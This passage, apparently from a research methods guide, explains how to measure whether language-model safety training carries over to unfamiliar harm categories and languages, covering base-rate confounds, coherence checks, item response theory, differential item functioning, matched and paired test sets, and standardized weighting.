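| Under 5% of training data | 29.7% | 7.5% | 22.2 | 75% | 1.65 |
| 5% or more | 16.5% | 4.4% | 12.1 | 73% | 1.46 |

The gain on the thinly covered categories is nearly twice as large in points but almost the same in relative terms, as we would expect if the new method stopped about three quarters of the remaining harmful answers everywhere. The larger gain in points would then come mostly from the higher starting rate.

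Two individual categories make a fairer comparison because their starting rates are similar. Malware and cyberattacks make up 2.1% of the training data, and their rate fell from 24.2% to 3.8%, a drop of 20.4 points, or 84%. Illegal activity makes up 26.1%, and its rate fell from 21.6% to 2.6%, a drop of 19.0 points, or 88%. There is little sign here that thin coverage made the new method more helpful, although two categories are weak evidence and they differ in more than coverage.

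### Base models that already refuse

This approach assumes that the base model hasn't learned to refuse. Peng, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* that the base models of all three families they studied already refuse harmful requests to some extent. One plausible reason is that web text now contains many chatbot conversations, including refusals.

Some developers deliberately add safety data to pretraining. Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text in which they had rewritten harmful passages to explain the dangers. They also added dialogues in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, articles on moral questions, and a special marker for unsafe text. Before any instruction tuning, their model gave harmful completions 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a model with standard pretraining.

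After instruction tuning with safety data, both kinds of model had rates near zero. The same tuning lowered the rate by about 44 points in one and 11 in the other because the second started with a lower rate. A researcher who compares point drops across model families could easily mistake a safer starting point for weaker safety training.

Safety data in pretraining can also undermine the held-out set. The refusal dialogues of Maini and colleagues cover malware, fraud, privacy violations and several other harms. If a researcher leaves fraud out of the later safety training and tests on it, the tuned model may refuse because of its pretraining data. It is a warning sign if the base model responds harmfully much less often in the held-out category than in others of similar severity.

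The researcher has to measure the base rate, because a description of the pretraining data isn't enough to predict it. Maini and colleagues also trained a model on only the safest web text. After instruction tuning and some further training on mathematics problems, that model gave harmful answers 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on unfiltered text.

If the base model refuses often, an older base model from another family may sort the requests into strata better. It can't serve as the baseline for difference in differences, though, because the tuned model wasn't trained from it.

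### Incompetence that looks like safety

A low base rate can also mean that the model is unable to answer. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another "base" model that had already been instruction-tuned, on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language. Its refusal rate was 100%, which looks like perfect safety.

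A judge model rated the language of 96.2% of these refusals as low quality and 0.4% as high quality. When someone asked how to steal candles from a shop, the tested model rambled about the shop. It doesn't refuse in either of the harmful examples the paper prints. The judge's instructions defined a response as safe if it contained nothing harmful, so nonsense counted as safe. On 200 ordinary Hausa prompts, the tested model scored only 25.6% for helpfulness. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that it seemed safe largely because it could barely write Hausa.

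If a researcher trains a model to refuse in English and uses Hausa as the held-out set, the base rate in Hausa is 0% and can't fall, so the training will appear to have had no effect there under difference in differences. Stratifying wouldn't help, because every Hausa request would count as extremely easy. All four models that Lemofouet and colleagues trained also had refusal rates of 100%, even though the quality of their Hausa varied widely.

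Incoherent text can also push the measured rate up. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained chat models on ordinary tasks and then gave them 1,840 harmful requests. Some models trained on multiple-choice science questions replied with little more than a single letter, and the judge model, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these replies unsafe. One Qwen model's measured rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after this training, while training on mathematics problems lowered it to 8.5%. A judge could also mislabel fragments from an untuned base model, and its errors could raise the measured rate on one set and lower it on the other.

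### Checking coherence and capability

Researchers should therefore check that the reference model can write sensible answers before they interpret its harmful-response rate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to another language model. High perplexity often means garbled text. They used GPT-2, which works for English but would be little use for Hausa. Perplexity also misses a fluent answer to the wrong question, so it should only be the first of several checks:

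1. Have the judge choose between three labels: harmful answer, coherent response without harmful content, and incoherent or off-topic. With only two labels, nonsense has to count as either safe or harmful.
2. Have a person who knows the language read at least 50 responses from each set.
3. Write harmless requests that match each set in language, format, subject and length. For a set of requests about breaking into email accounts, these could ask how to set up a new account or recover one's own. A model that can't answer these probably can't answer the harmful ones either.
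4. Report the share of incoherent responses and the score on the harmless requests for each set separately.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* also scores knowledge, willingness to comply and writing quality separately, in chat models with their safeguards removed.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses to the held-out requests, of which 210 are harmful, 90 are coherent but not harmful, and 700 are incoherent. Harmful answers make up 21% of all responses but 70% of the coherent ones. The second figure is closer to what the researcher wants, but it isn't fully reliable, because the model may be coherent mainly on simple requests, which could be more or less likely than the rest to get a harmful answer.

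If incoherence is rare in both sets and occurs at about the same rate, the researcher can use the scores. If it is common in only one, a larger base model or a few sample answers in the prompt may fix it. When neither works, the base model can't measure that set's difficulty, and the researcher should rely on severity and intent ratings instead.

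## Estimating prompt difficulty from many models

Difficulty scores from a single base model reflect that model's quirks. Averaging over many models reduces their effect, but a plain average misleads when different models answer different requests, because a request will look hard if it went mostly to unsafe models. Item response theory (IRT) separates the difficulty of a request from the safety of the models that answered it. It comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different tests. In safety research, each language model is a test-taker, each request is a question, and a safe response is a correct answer.

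### The two-parameter formula

The version of IRT that safety researchers mostly use puts the chance of a safe response at

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

- $\theta$ is the model's **ability**, or how safely it responds in general. A model that refuses everything has a high ability in this sense.
- $b$ is the request's **difficulty**, the ability at which a model has an even chance of responding safely.
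- $a$ is the request's **discrimination**, or how steeply the chance of a safe response rises around that point.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

A model with an ability of 1 responds safely 82% of the time to requests with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0, because $a(\theta - b)$ is 1.5. If the difficulty is 2 instead, the product is −1.5 and the model responds safely 18% of the time. If the in-distribution set contained the easier requests and the held-out set the harder ones, the raw gap would be 64 points, although the model's ability is the same on both.

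The gap also depends on discrimination. The same two difficulties produce a gap of only 24 points when discrimination is 0.5 and about 90 points when it is 3. Matching the sets on $b$ alone is therefore not enough. Two requests can both have a difficulty of 0, yet this model will answer one harmfully 38% of the time ($a = 0.5$) and the other 5% of the time ($a = 3$). Matching on the predicted chance of a harmful answer at one stated ability is better because that chance depends on both parameters.

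### Putting both sets on one scale

The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If we add 1 to every ability and every difficulty, $\theta - b$ stays the same and so does every prediction. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale, for instance by setting the mean of their models' abilities to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

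If different models answer the two sets, difficulties from separate fits aren't comparable, because each fit sets the average safety of its own group of models to 0. Suppose one group is one unit safer than the other on average. A request that gets a difficulty of 1 from the less safe group then gets 0 from the safer one.

The simplest remedy is to have the same reference models answer both sets and to fit all the responses together. If that is impossible, both groups of models can answer a shared set of requests, called anchors. If the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 in one fit and 1.2 in the other, the researcher subtracts 1 from every difficulty in the second fit. If the units also differ, the researcher rescales the difficulties as well, so that the anchors are equally spread out in both fits. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a method that calibrates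 anchors once on a fixed panel of models and later places new requests on the same scale. Any method that uses anchors relies on them being equally hard for both groups.

With both sets on one scale, a researcher can estimate the tuned model's ability separately from each set. If the two estimates agree, difficulty accounts for the raw gap. In the running invented example, the base model gave harmful answers to 50% of in-distribution requests and 70% of held-out ones, a difference of 0.85 in log-odds. Suppose a panel of reference models shows the same difference, every request has a discrimination of 1.5, and the requests within each set are equally difficult. The held-out requests are then 0.56 units harder. A tuned model with the same ability on both sets would give harmful answers to 15.7% of held-out requests, so difficulty explains 8.3 of the 10.3 points in the raw gap. The actual rate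 is 17.7%, so the tuned model's ability is about 0.1 units lower on the held-out set.

The log-odds comparison with the base model also gave 15.7%, because a shift in difficulty is a shift in log-odds when every request discriminates equally. Real requests discriminate unequally, so the two methods give different results on them.

Ability estimates are unreliable for very safe models. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that 67 of 77 models responded safely to over 95% of the 1,000 prompts in the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, yet the estimated abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The estimate for a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 could change substantially if it failed on two or three more.

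### The reference models

As with any measure of difficulty, the reference models must not include the tuned model or its siblings, or the difficulty scores will absorb part of the gap. The tuned model's response makes up a tenth of the evidence on each request in a panel of ten models, and about half a percent in a panel of 192. Leaving it out has no downside even in the larger panel, where several siblings and earlier checkpoints together could make up a much larger share of the evidence.

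Even unrelated chat models can cause a similar problem, because most have had safety training. If many developers trained on the public dataset that supplies the in-distribution set, the reference models will do well on those requests because they are familiar. Adjusting for difficulty would then remove some of the effect of unfamiliarity, which is what the researcher wants to measure. Scores from an untuned base model don't have this weakness, so it's worth checking whether they rank the sets the same way as the chat models' scores.

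Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulty and discrimination describe requests only relative to the models tested. The panel therefore needs models both safer and less safe than the tuned model. If nearly every reference model passes nearly every request, we learn little about which requests are harder. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited the HELM Safety leaderboard and found this problem in three of the four datasets they considered, where models passed 92% to 94% of requests on average. Only the HarmBench results varied enough to analyse.

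The number of models also matters. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter formula to eight benchmarks with up to 192 chat models, which they believe is the largest study of its kind. The benchmarks cover harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and truthfulness. Each model gave one response per request at a temperature of zero, and each response was scored by the judge its benchmark prescribes. The researchers dropped requests on which all models did the same, leaving 5,067 of 5,255.

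Exams usually have thousands of test-takers and far fewer questions. Here there are far fewer models than requests, which makes the estimates unstable. If every model above a certain ability responds safely to a request and every model below it responds unsafely, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. If nearly all models pass a request, its estimated difficulty can fall towards minus infinity. The usual fix is regularization, which pulls extreme estimates back towards ordinary values.

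To test how much regularization helps, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two random halves and fitted the formula to each. They took the 25 requests with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Without regularization, 28% remained on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With it, 68% and 76% remained. Even with regularization, then, the requests that are most informative with one panel of models would be noticeably less informative with another. The test covers only extreme values of discrimination, though, and doesn't show how stable the difficulty estimates are.

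Another option is to give every request the same discrimination, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reject this because discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark. But Stewart and colleagues, who had 81 models, found that the simpler formula better predicted held-out HarmBench results. Its log-loss, an error measure for predicted probabilities, was 0.330, against 0.470 for the two-parameter formula.

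Stewart and colleagues don't explain that difference, but the most likely cause is that 81 models are too few to estimate a separate discrimination for each of 398 requests. With a panel of that size, the simpler formula is probably safer.

### One dimension or several

The two-parameter formula gives each model a single ability, so a model with a higher ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every item (*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, 2026). This prediction is wrong if one model is strict about weapons and lax about fraud, and another is the reverse. The estimated difficulty of a weapons request would then depend on which kind of model was more common in the panel.

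Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether one ability is enough, using the 134 models with complete scores. They estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark, then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many measured ones. One factor explained 47% of the variance in ability, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors as follows:

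- **Refusal strictness:** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, at the other.
- **Truthfulness:** TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
- **Contextual harm:** AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

They can't say whether two or three dimensions is right, but their tests clearly reject one.

Some of this separation may come from differences in how the benchmarks are judged. The four benchmarks in the first group are all judged by language models, the two in the second by smaller trained scorers, and the two in the third by string matching. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, so it would be odd for it to group with TruthfulQA rather than HarmBench if scoring played no part.

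Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, conclude instead that a single ability is enough to model refusals. They sampled ten responses to each prompt in MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. The strongest dimension in the results accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the next, well above the ratio of 3 they required. Models that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others.

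On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline. Noise could account for the lower ratio, because they sampled only one response per prompt there. In their simulation of data with one true dimension, that dimension explained 73% of the variance with ten responses per prompt and 24% with one.

| | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Stewart and colleagues |
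|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Eight benchmarks, including harmless lookalikes and factual questions | 315 harmful prompts in ten languages | 398 HarmBench requests |
| Models analysed | 134 | 61 configurations of 16 models | 81 |
| Judges | A different one for most benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | Two language models |
| Dimensions | Two or three | One dominant | More than one |

The choice of requests probably explains much of the disagreement. Refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and avoiding false statements are different tasks, and only the first appears in MultiJail. The HarmBench audit supports this explanation. About a quarter of HarmBench requests are for copyrighted text, and Stewart and colleagues note that reproducing such text depends mostly on what a model has memorized. When they estimated separate abilities for each model on direct requests, requests embedded in a longer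 scenario, and copyright requests, log-loss fell to 0.258, from 0.322 for the best result with one ability. After they removed the copyright requests, separating the other two types lowered log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278.

The choice of models may also matter. In the multilingual study, some Grok configurations responded unsafely up to 28.1% of the time, while no other family exceeded 11.8%. A family that is much less safe than the rest on everything can create a strong first dimension by itself. The studies also apply different standards, and one dimension can dominate even when adding others improves the fit.

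Agent benchmarks, which test models that act through software tools, look even less one-dimensional. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks in its audit and does not conclude that there is a general safety factor.

A single difficulty number is reasonable for matching when both sets contain harmful requests of the same type and format, scored by the same judge. It is risky when only one set contains copyright requests or long scenarios. Two such sets can be equally hard for the average reference model but not for a tuned model that complied with copyright requests unusually often even before its safety training. The gap between the matched sets would then reflect that earlier tendency. Matching within each type avoids this if both sets contain that type.

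### Prompt hardness and language difficulty

Zhang and colleagues extend the two-parameter formula to several languages. For prompt $i$, model $j$ and language $L$,

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})\big),$$

where the ability is $\theta_j + \delta_{jL}$ and the difficulty is $\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL}$.

Here $\alpha_i$ is the prompt's discrimination, $\beta_i$ its difficulty in English, and $\theta_j$ the model's ability in English. The other three terms are zero in English:

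- $\gamma_L$ is how much harder the language makes every prompt, for every model.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is how much harder it makes this particular prompt, beyond the general effect.
- $\delta_{jL}$ is how much safer or less safe this particular model is in the language.

Suppose a prompt has a discrimination of 1.5 and an English difficulty of 0, and a model has an ability of 1. The model responds safely 82% of the time in English. In a language where $\gamma$ is 0.3, $\tau$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is −0.2, the model's ability and the prompt's difficulty are both 0.8, so the rate falls to 50%.

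In a test of whether refusal carries over from English to Swahili, it is safer to match on $\beta$, the English difficulty, and leave $\gamma$ in the gap. If all the reference models learned to refuse mainly in English, their shared failure in Swahili ends up in $\gamma$. Subtracting $\gamma$ as a nuisance, and counting only $\delta$ as the failure to generalize, would then hide the problem under study.

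The formula also needs anchors, because raising $\gamma$ by 0.2 and lowering every $\tau$ by 0.2 would leave all the predictions unchanged. The researchers chose them in four steps:

1. They kept only prompts with a safe-response rate between 5% and 95%.
2. For each of these, they calculated Lord's chi-squared, a statistic that grows as a prompt's fitted curve in another language departs from its curve in English.
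3. They averaged the statistic over the languages and took the 40 prompts with the lowest values.
4. They pulled $\tau$ for these prompts strongly towards zero, without fixing it there.

For the other 275 prompts, the study used a weaker assumption that most values of $\tau$ are near zero and a few are large. Its first version reports that standard methods of choosing anchors failed because hardly any prompt behaves identically in all ten languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) instead anchors on the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages. Both rules can detect only relative stability, so if translation weakened nearly every prompt by the same amount, the anchors would be weakened too, and the effect would look like language difficulty.

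Large values of $\tau$ help find broken prompts. Among the 50 prompts with the most extreme values, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations, including "hot-wire a car", which became "warm a car". Explaining how to warm a car isn't a safety failure, so such prompts should be removed from a held-out set. Overall, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$.

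Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok's unsafe-response rate averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Correcting for failures to understand Bengali changed the rates by less than one percentage point, so incomprehension doesn't explain the gap. The 22 configurations aren't independent, because most are the same few models at different sampling settings. With one setting per model, six of 16 models (37.5%) failed most often in English.

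Zhang and colleagues suggest that prompts written in English to get around safeguards may work best in English. Whatever the cause, no single figure for a language's difficulty fits both Grok and the GPT models. A Bengali held-out set would give Grok a raw gap of about −10 points, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

### Differential item functioning

A request shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group of models than for another group of equal ability. The $\tau$ term applies the same idea to languages. Two groups can differ in overall safety without any request showing DIF. In the HarmBench audit, closed models passed 77.6% of requests and open-weight models passed 50.7%, but no request showed DIF between them at the strict threshold.

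Stewart and colleagues tested for DIF by sorting models into three bands of ability and comparing the groups within each band. In band $s$, let $A_s$ and $B_s$ be the numbers of safe and unsafe responses from the first group, $C_s$ and $D_s$ the same for the second group, and $N_s$ the total. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s} .$$

A value of 1 means no difference. Suppose each group has four models in each band. In the low, middle and high bands, 2, 3 and 4 of the first group's models respond safely, compared with 1, 2 and 3 of the second group's. The ratio is then 2.0/0.5 = 4. Even a ratio this large could easily be luck, because it comes from one extra safe response per band. To set a threshold, the researchers simulated 5,000 datasets without any DIF and recorded the most extreme ratio in each. They flagged a request only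 if its ratio was more extreme than 95% of these recorded ratios.

A comparison of 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models found differential item functioning (DIF) in 13 of the 398 requests when models were matched on a single HarmBench ability, but in only one when they were matched on ability within each of the three request types. A likely reason is that two models can tie overall while one is stricter about copyright and the other about direct requests, which makes individual requests seem to favour one developer.

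The developers' models may still behave differently despite the drop from 13 to 1. An ability estimated from copyright requests alone will absorb any difference between developers that affects all of those requests. The threshold is also strict, and with a looser one that would flag about 20 requests by chance, the count fell from 94 to 50, so some differences probably remain. Models from the same developer share training methods, so the 21 models provide less evidence than 21 independent ones would.

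Differential item functioning (DIF) can bias a matched gap. If the tuned model is a Llama model and the held-out set contains many requests that are unusually hard for Llama models, a mixed panel will underestimate how hard those requests are for the tuned model, and the matched gap will be too large. A researcher can check for this by comparing the Llama reference models with the rest of the panel, and can then drop the flagged requests or estimate their difficulty from the Llama models alone.

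The same check must never compare the tuned model with the reference models. If the tuned model learned to refuse only familiar categories, it will do worse on held-out requests than its ability on the in-distribution set predicts. Those requests will show DIF, and dropping them would remove the evidence that the training failed to generalize.

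## Matching and reweighting the two sets

Once the requests have ratings, a researcher can choose requests so that both sets have the same mix of ratings, or keep the sets as they are and weight the results. Choosing requests works best before anyone has collected the held-out set.

### Quotas

A quota fixes how many requests a set contains from each stratum. In the running invented example, the in-distribution set has 200 low-, 300 medium- and 500 high-severity requests, so the researcher would collect held-out requests in the same numbers. If intent must also match, the quotas should cover combinations such as "high severity, dual-use". Otherwise the severe requests could be mostly dual-use in one set and mostly malicious in the other, even though the totals match.

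Filling the quotas from a large pool of candidates wastes most of the pool. If only 10% of candidates are highly severe, as in the invented held-out set, finding 500 highly severe requests takes 5,000 candidates. Sending all 5,000 to the model and weighting the results would give the matched gap a 95% interval of about ±1.8 points, compared with ±2.3 points for the 1,000 requests that fill the quotas. Discarding the rest makes sense only if judging responses is expensive, for instance because people do it.

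The alternative is to have people write requests to a specified difficulty and severity. Independent raters still need to score the finished requests, because a writer asked for a severe request may write a blunt one instead.

### GSM1k, a test built to match another

Mathematics testing offers a well-documented precedent. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Many researchers came to suspect that models had trained on its test questions. To find out, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems meant to be equally hard. A model that did worse on GSM1k would then owe part of its GSM8K score to familiarity. They built it as follows:

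1. They estimated the difficulty of each GSM8K problem by counting the arithmetic operations in its solution.
2. They asked human writers for problems with a given number of steps, in the same proportions as GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems of the requested difficulty.
3. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 survived this stage and 1,375 passed a final audit.
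4. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers, so the researchers dropped another 170 to bring the answer sizes into line.

They then checked in three ways whether the two sets matched. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two language models trained only on data from before 2021, did about equally well on both sets.

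The last two checks are weak. Only 14 people took the timed test. If a separate group of 14 solved each set, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 fewer to 1.1 more problems solved on GSM1k, so GSM1k could still be about a tenth slower to solve. Models as weak as these two solve so few problems of this kind that a difference in difficulty would hardly show.

The worst models scored about 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. This variation is some evidence that GSM1k isn't simply harder, since a harder test should lower every model's score. But the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, and a small difference in difficulty has little effect on scores that high. It also has little effect on safety-tuned models whose harmful-response rates are near zero.

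Zhang, Da and colleagues caution that the two sets are "only highly similar, but not identically distributed". Braun (2026) argues in *Excess Separability* that memorization, imperfect matching and overfitting to GSM8K's surface conventions explain the drops equally well. He suggests checking whether a classifier that sees only the text can tell the two sets apart. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise concludes that the GSM1k results don't separate contamination from all other explanations.

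Even a team that commissioned over 2,000 problems and matched them on two properties couldn't rule out a difference in a third. Harmful requests are harder to match than arithmetic problems because they have no measure comparable to the number of solution steps. A matched set also has to stay private to remain held out. Scale AI's *gsm1k* repository is now public, so newer models may have trained on those problems too.

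### Pairs

For some shifts, the researcher can put the same harmful goal in both sets, with a different form in each. A request for help forging an invoice could appear in English in one set and in Swahili in the other, or as a plain question in one and as a code comment in the other. The two versions are equally severe by design, because the person wants the same thing.

Pairs work for shifts in language or format but not for a new harm category, because the goal changes. For example, a request to forge an invoice has no stalking version. The researcher could pair it with a stalking request of equal severity, but that depends on the ratings, just as quotas do.

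Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a small test of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 100 HarmBench requests in English and their machine translations into five other languages. Pairing requests this way matches their severity but not the model's ability to answer them. He left out the 25 copyright requests because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. On the other 75, the model gave no unsafe responses in English and five to eight in each of the other languages.

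| Language | Direct requests, unsafe of 50 | Requests with added context, unsafe of 25 | Total of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Gaikwad pooled the five languages and got a p-value of 0.0013 for the difference from English. That test treats the 375 non-English responses as independent, although they come from the same 75 goals. A safer test compares one language at a time with English and counts only the goals where the two responses had different outcomes. For Bengali, all eight such goals had an unsafe response in Bengali and a safe one in English. If neither language were riskier, a split that lopsided would happen about once in 128 tries. For Tagalog, which had five such goals, an equally lopsided split would happen once in 16 tries.

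The wording of the requests can't explain these differences unless translation changed their meaning, but labelling errors could explain them. A small guard model labelled all the responses, and Gaikwad notes that no Yoruba speaker checked the six unsafe labels behind the 24% rate on Yoruba requests with added context.

### Analysing pairs

If the held-out version alone gets a harmful answer in $b$ of $n$ pairs, and the in-distribution version alone does in $c$ of them, the gap and its standard error are

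$$\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

In a separate invented case with 1,000 pairs, 40 goals get harmful answers in both languages, 50 only in Swahili and 20 only in English. The harmful answer rate is therefore 9% in Swahili and 6% in English, a gap of 3 points with a 95% interval of ±1.6 points. With two unrelated sets of 1,000 requests and the same rates, the interval would be ±2.3 points. Pairing narrows the interval here because the model fails on many of the same goals in both languages, which cancels much of the variation between goals.

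If a researcher samples only one response to each version of a request, the results can still differ by chance. In their multilingual study, Zhang and colleagues found that models were less consistent across ten samples in languages with little training data, where more prompts got a mixture of safe and unsafe responses. Sampling each version several times is therefore better. The researcher should average the samples within each version before comparing versions, because ten samples of one goal provide less evidence than ten goals.

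### Where pairs can go wrong

Pairs can differ in unintended ways. GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test, took 100 GSM8K questions and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. The GSM-Symbolic paper reported that all 25 models tested did worse on the variants, and concluded that the models couldn't truly reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models using an analysis that gave each question its own baseline difficulty. Only eight showed a statistically significant change with the original prompts. The paper also found that the numbers in the variants were larger on average, and controlling for this removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. Similarly, a translator who makes every request slightly more formal or slightly vaguer could change the results of a safety test.

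*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) points out that HarmBench requests are short and direct, so a paraphrase mostly restates them. Many WildGuard prompts wrap the request in an elaborate adversarial framing, which a paraphrase changes. Pairs built from such prompts can differ in framing as well as in the property under study.

Literal translation also leaves the request set in its original culture. *How I Aligned Your Model* therefore compares three versions of its prompts: English, translated, and localized with groups, institutions and events from a place where the language is spoken. Comparing the English and translated versions isolates the effect of language, while comparing the translated and localized versions shows the effect of local references. Localization lowered the harmful-response rate for five of the seven leading models on HarmBench and six of the seven on WildGuard, but raised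 it for Apertus-8B and an instruction-tuned Olmo model. The localized request may no longer be equally severe, though, since a false rumour about a group can be far more dangerous in one country than in another.

The most realistic requests often have no match in the other set. Zhang and colleagues mention LinguaSafe, a 12-language benchmark that includes some prompts native speakers wrote from scratch, which have no counterparts in other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) calls for safety tests that go beyond translated benchmarks. Translated pairs are the right tool for testing whether a model's refusal of familiar harms carries over to Swahili, but they can't show how safe the model is for Swahili speakers, who will ask for things that no English benchmark contains.

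### Direct standardization

If both sets already exist, the researcher could trim them so that each stratum has the same number of requests in both. In the running example, that would discard 400 requests from each set and leave 200 low-, 300 medium- and 100 high-severity requests in each. Direct standardization makes the same kind of comparison without discarding any requests, by recalculating both rates as if the sets had the same mix of strata.

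Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the shares of stratum $k$ in the in-distribution and held-out sets, and let $r^I_k$ and $r^H_k$ be the model's harmful-response rates there. For a chosen mix $m_k$, the matched gap is

$$\sum_k m_k r^H_k - \sum_k m_k r^I_k = \sum_k m_k \,(r^H_k - r^I_k).$$

Weighting by the in-distribution mix gives the earlier result, a held-out rate of 9.3% and a gap of 1.9 points. Weighting by the held-out mix gives an in-distribution rate of 0.6 × 20% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 2% = 14.6%. The held-out rate stays at 17.7%, so the gap is 3.1 points.

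The two results differ because they are weighted averages of the same three differences with different weights. The differences are 4 points at low severity, 2 at medium and 1 at high. The in-distribution mix puts half its weight on high severity, where the difference is smallest, while the held-out mix puts 60% on low severity, where it is largest. If the difference were the same in every stratum, any mix would give the same result.

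The severity mix used for reweighting should match the claim. The in-distribution mix fits a claim such as "The model would do 1.9 points worse if requests as severe as the familiar ones came from the new category." The held-out mix fits a claim such as "Of the 17.7% rate on the new requests, 3.1 points come from the model handling them worse than familiar requests of equal severity." For most transfer claims, the in-distribution mix is the better default because several held-out sets can then share one reference. If the claim concerns a company's users and the company knows how severe their requests are, it should use their mix for both sets. Researchers should always choose the mix before seeing the results and publish the rate for each stratum, so that readers can apply a different mix.

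### Weights and effective sample size

Standardization amounts to giving each held-out request a weight of $p_k/q_k$, the stratum's share in the target mix divided by its share in the held-out set:

| Severity | Target share | Held-out share | Weight | Held-out requests | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 600 | 200 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| High | 50% | 10% | 5 | 100 | 500 |

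Each high-severity request now counts 15 times as much as a low-severity one, so the result depends heavily on just 100 requests. The effective sample size measures how much precision this costs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{600 \times \tfrac{1}{9} + 300 \times 1 + 100 \times 25} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2{,}867} \approx 349 .$$

The 1,000 weighted requests therefore carry roughly as much information as 349 equally weighted ones. This number is a useful warning, but it assumes that answers vary equally in every stratum. Here the heavily weighted requests have a rate of only 3%, which leaves little room for variation, so the real loss of precision is smaller. To get an interval for the matched gap, it is better to add up the variance stratum by stratum:

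$$\text{Var} = \sum_k m_k^2 \left( \frac{r^H_k(1-r^H_k)}{n^H_k} + \frac{r^I_k(1-r^I_k)}{n^I_k} \right),$$

where $n^H_k$ and $n^I_k$ are the numbers of requests in stratum $k$. With the in-distribution mix, the held-out set contributes 0.000112 and the in-distribution set 0.000064. The square root of the sum is 1.33 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 1.9 ± 2.6 points, or −0.7 to 4.5.

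With the held-out mix, the interval is 3.1 ± 4.2 points, even though the in-distribution weights give a larger effective sample size of 472. This mix triples the weight of 200 in-distribution requests with a 20% rate, where answers vary much more.

Both intervals include zero, so after matching, the data can't show whether the model handles unfamiliar requests worse, even though the raw gap of 10.3 points is far too large to be chance. The data do make a gap of 5 points unlikely for the in-distribution mix.

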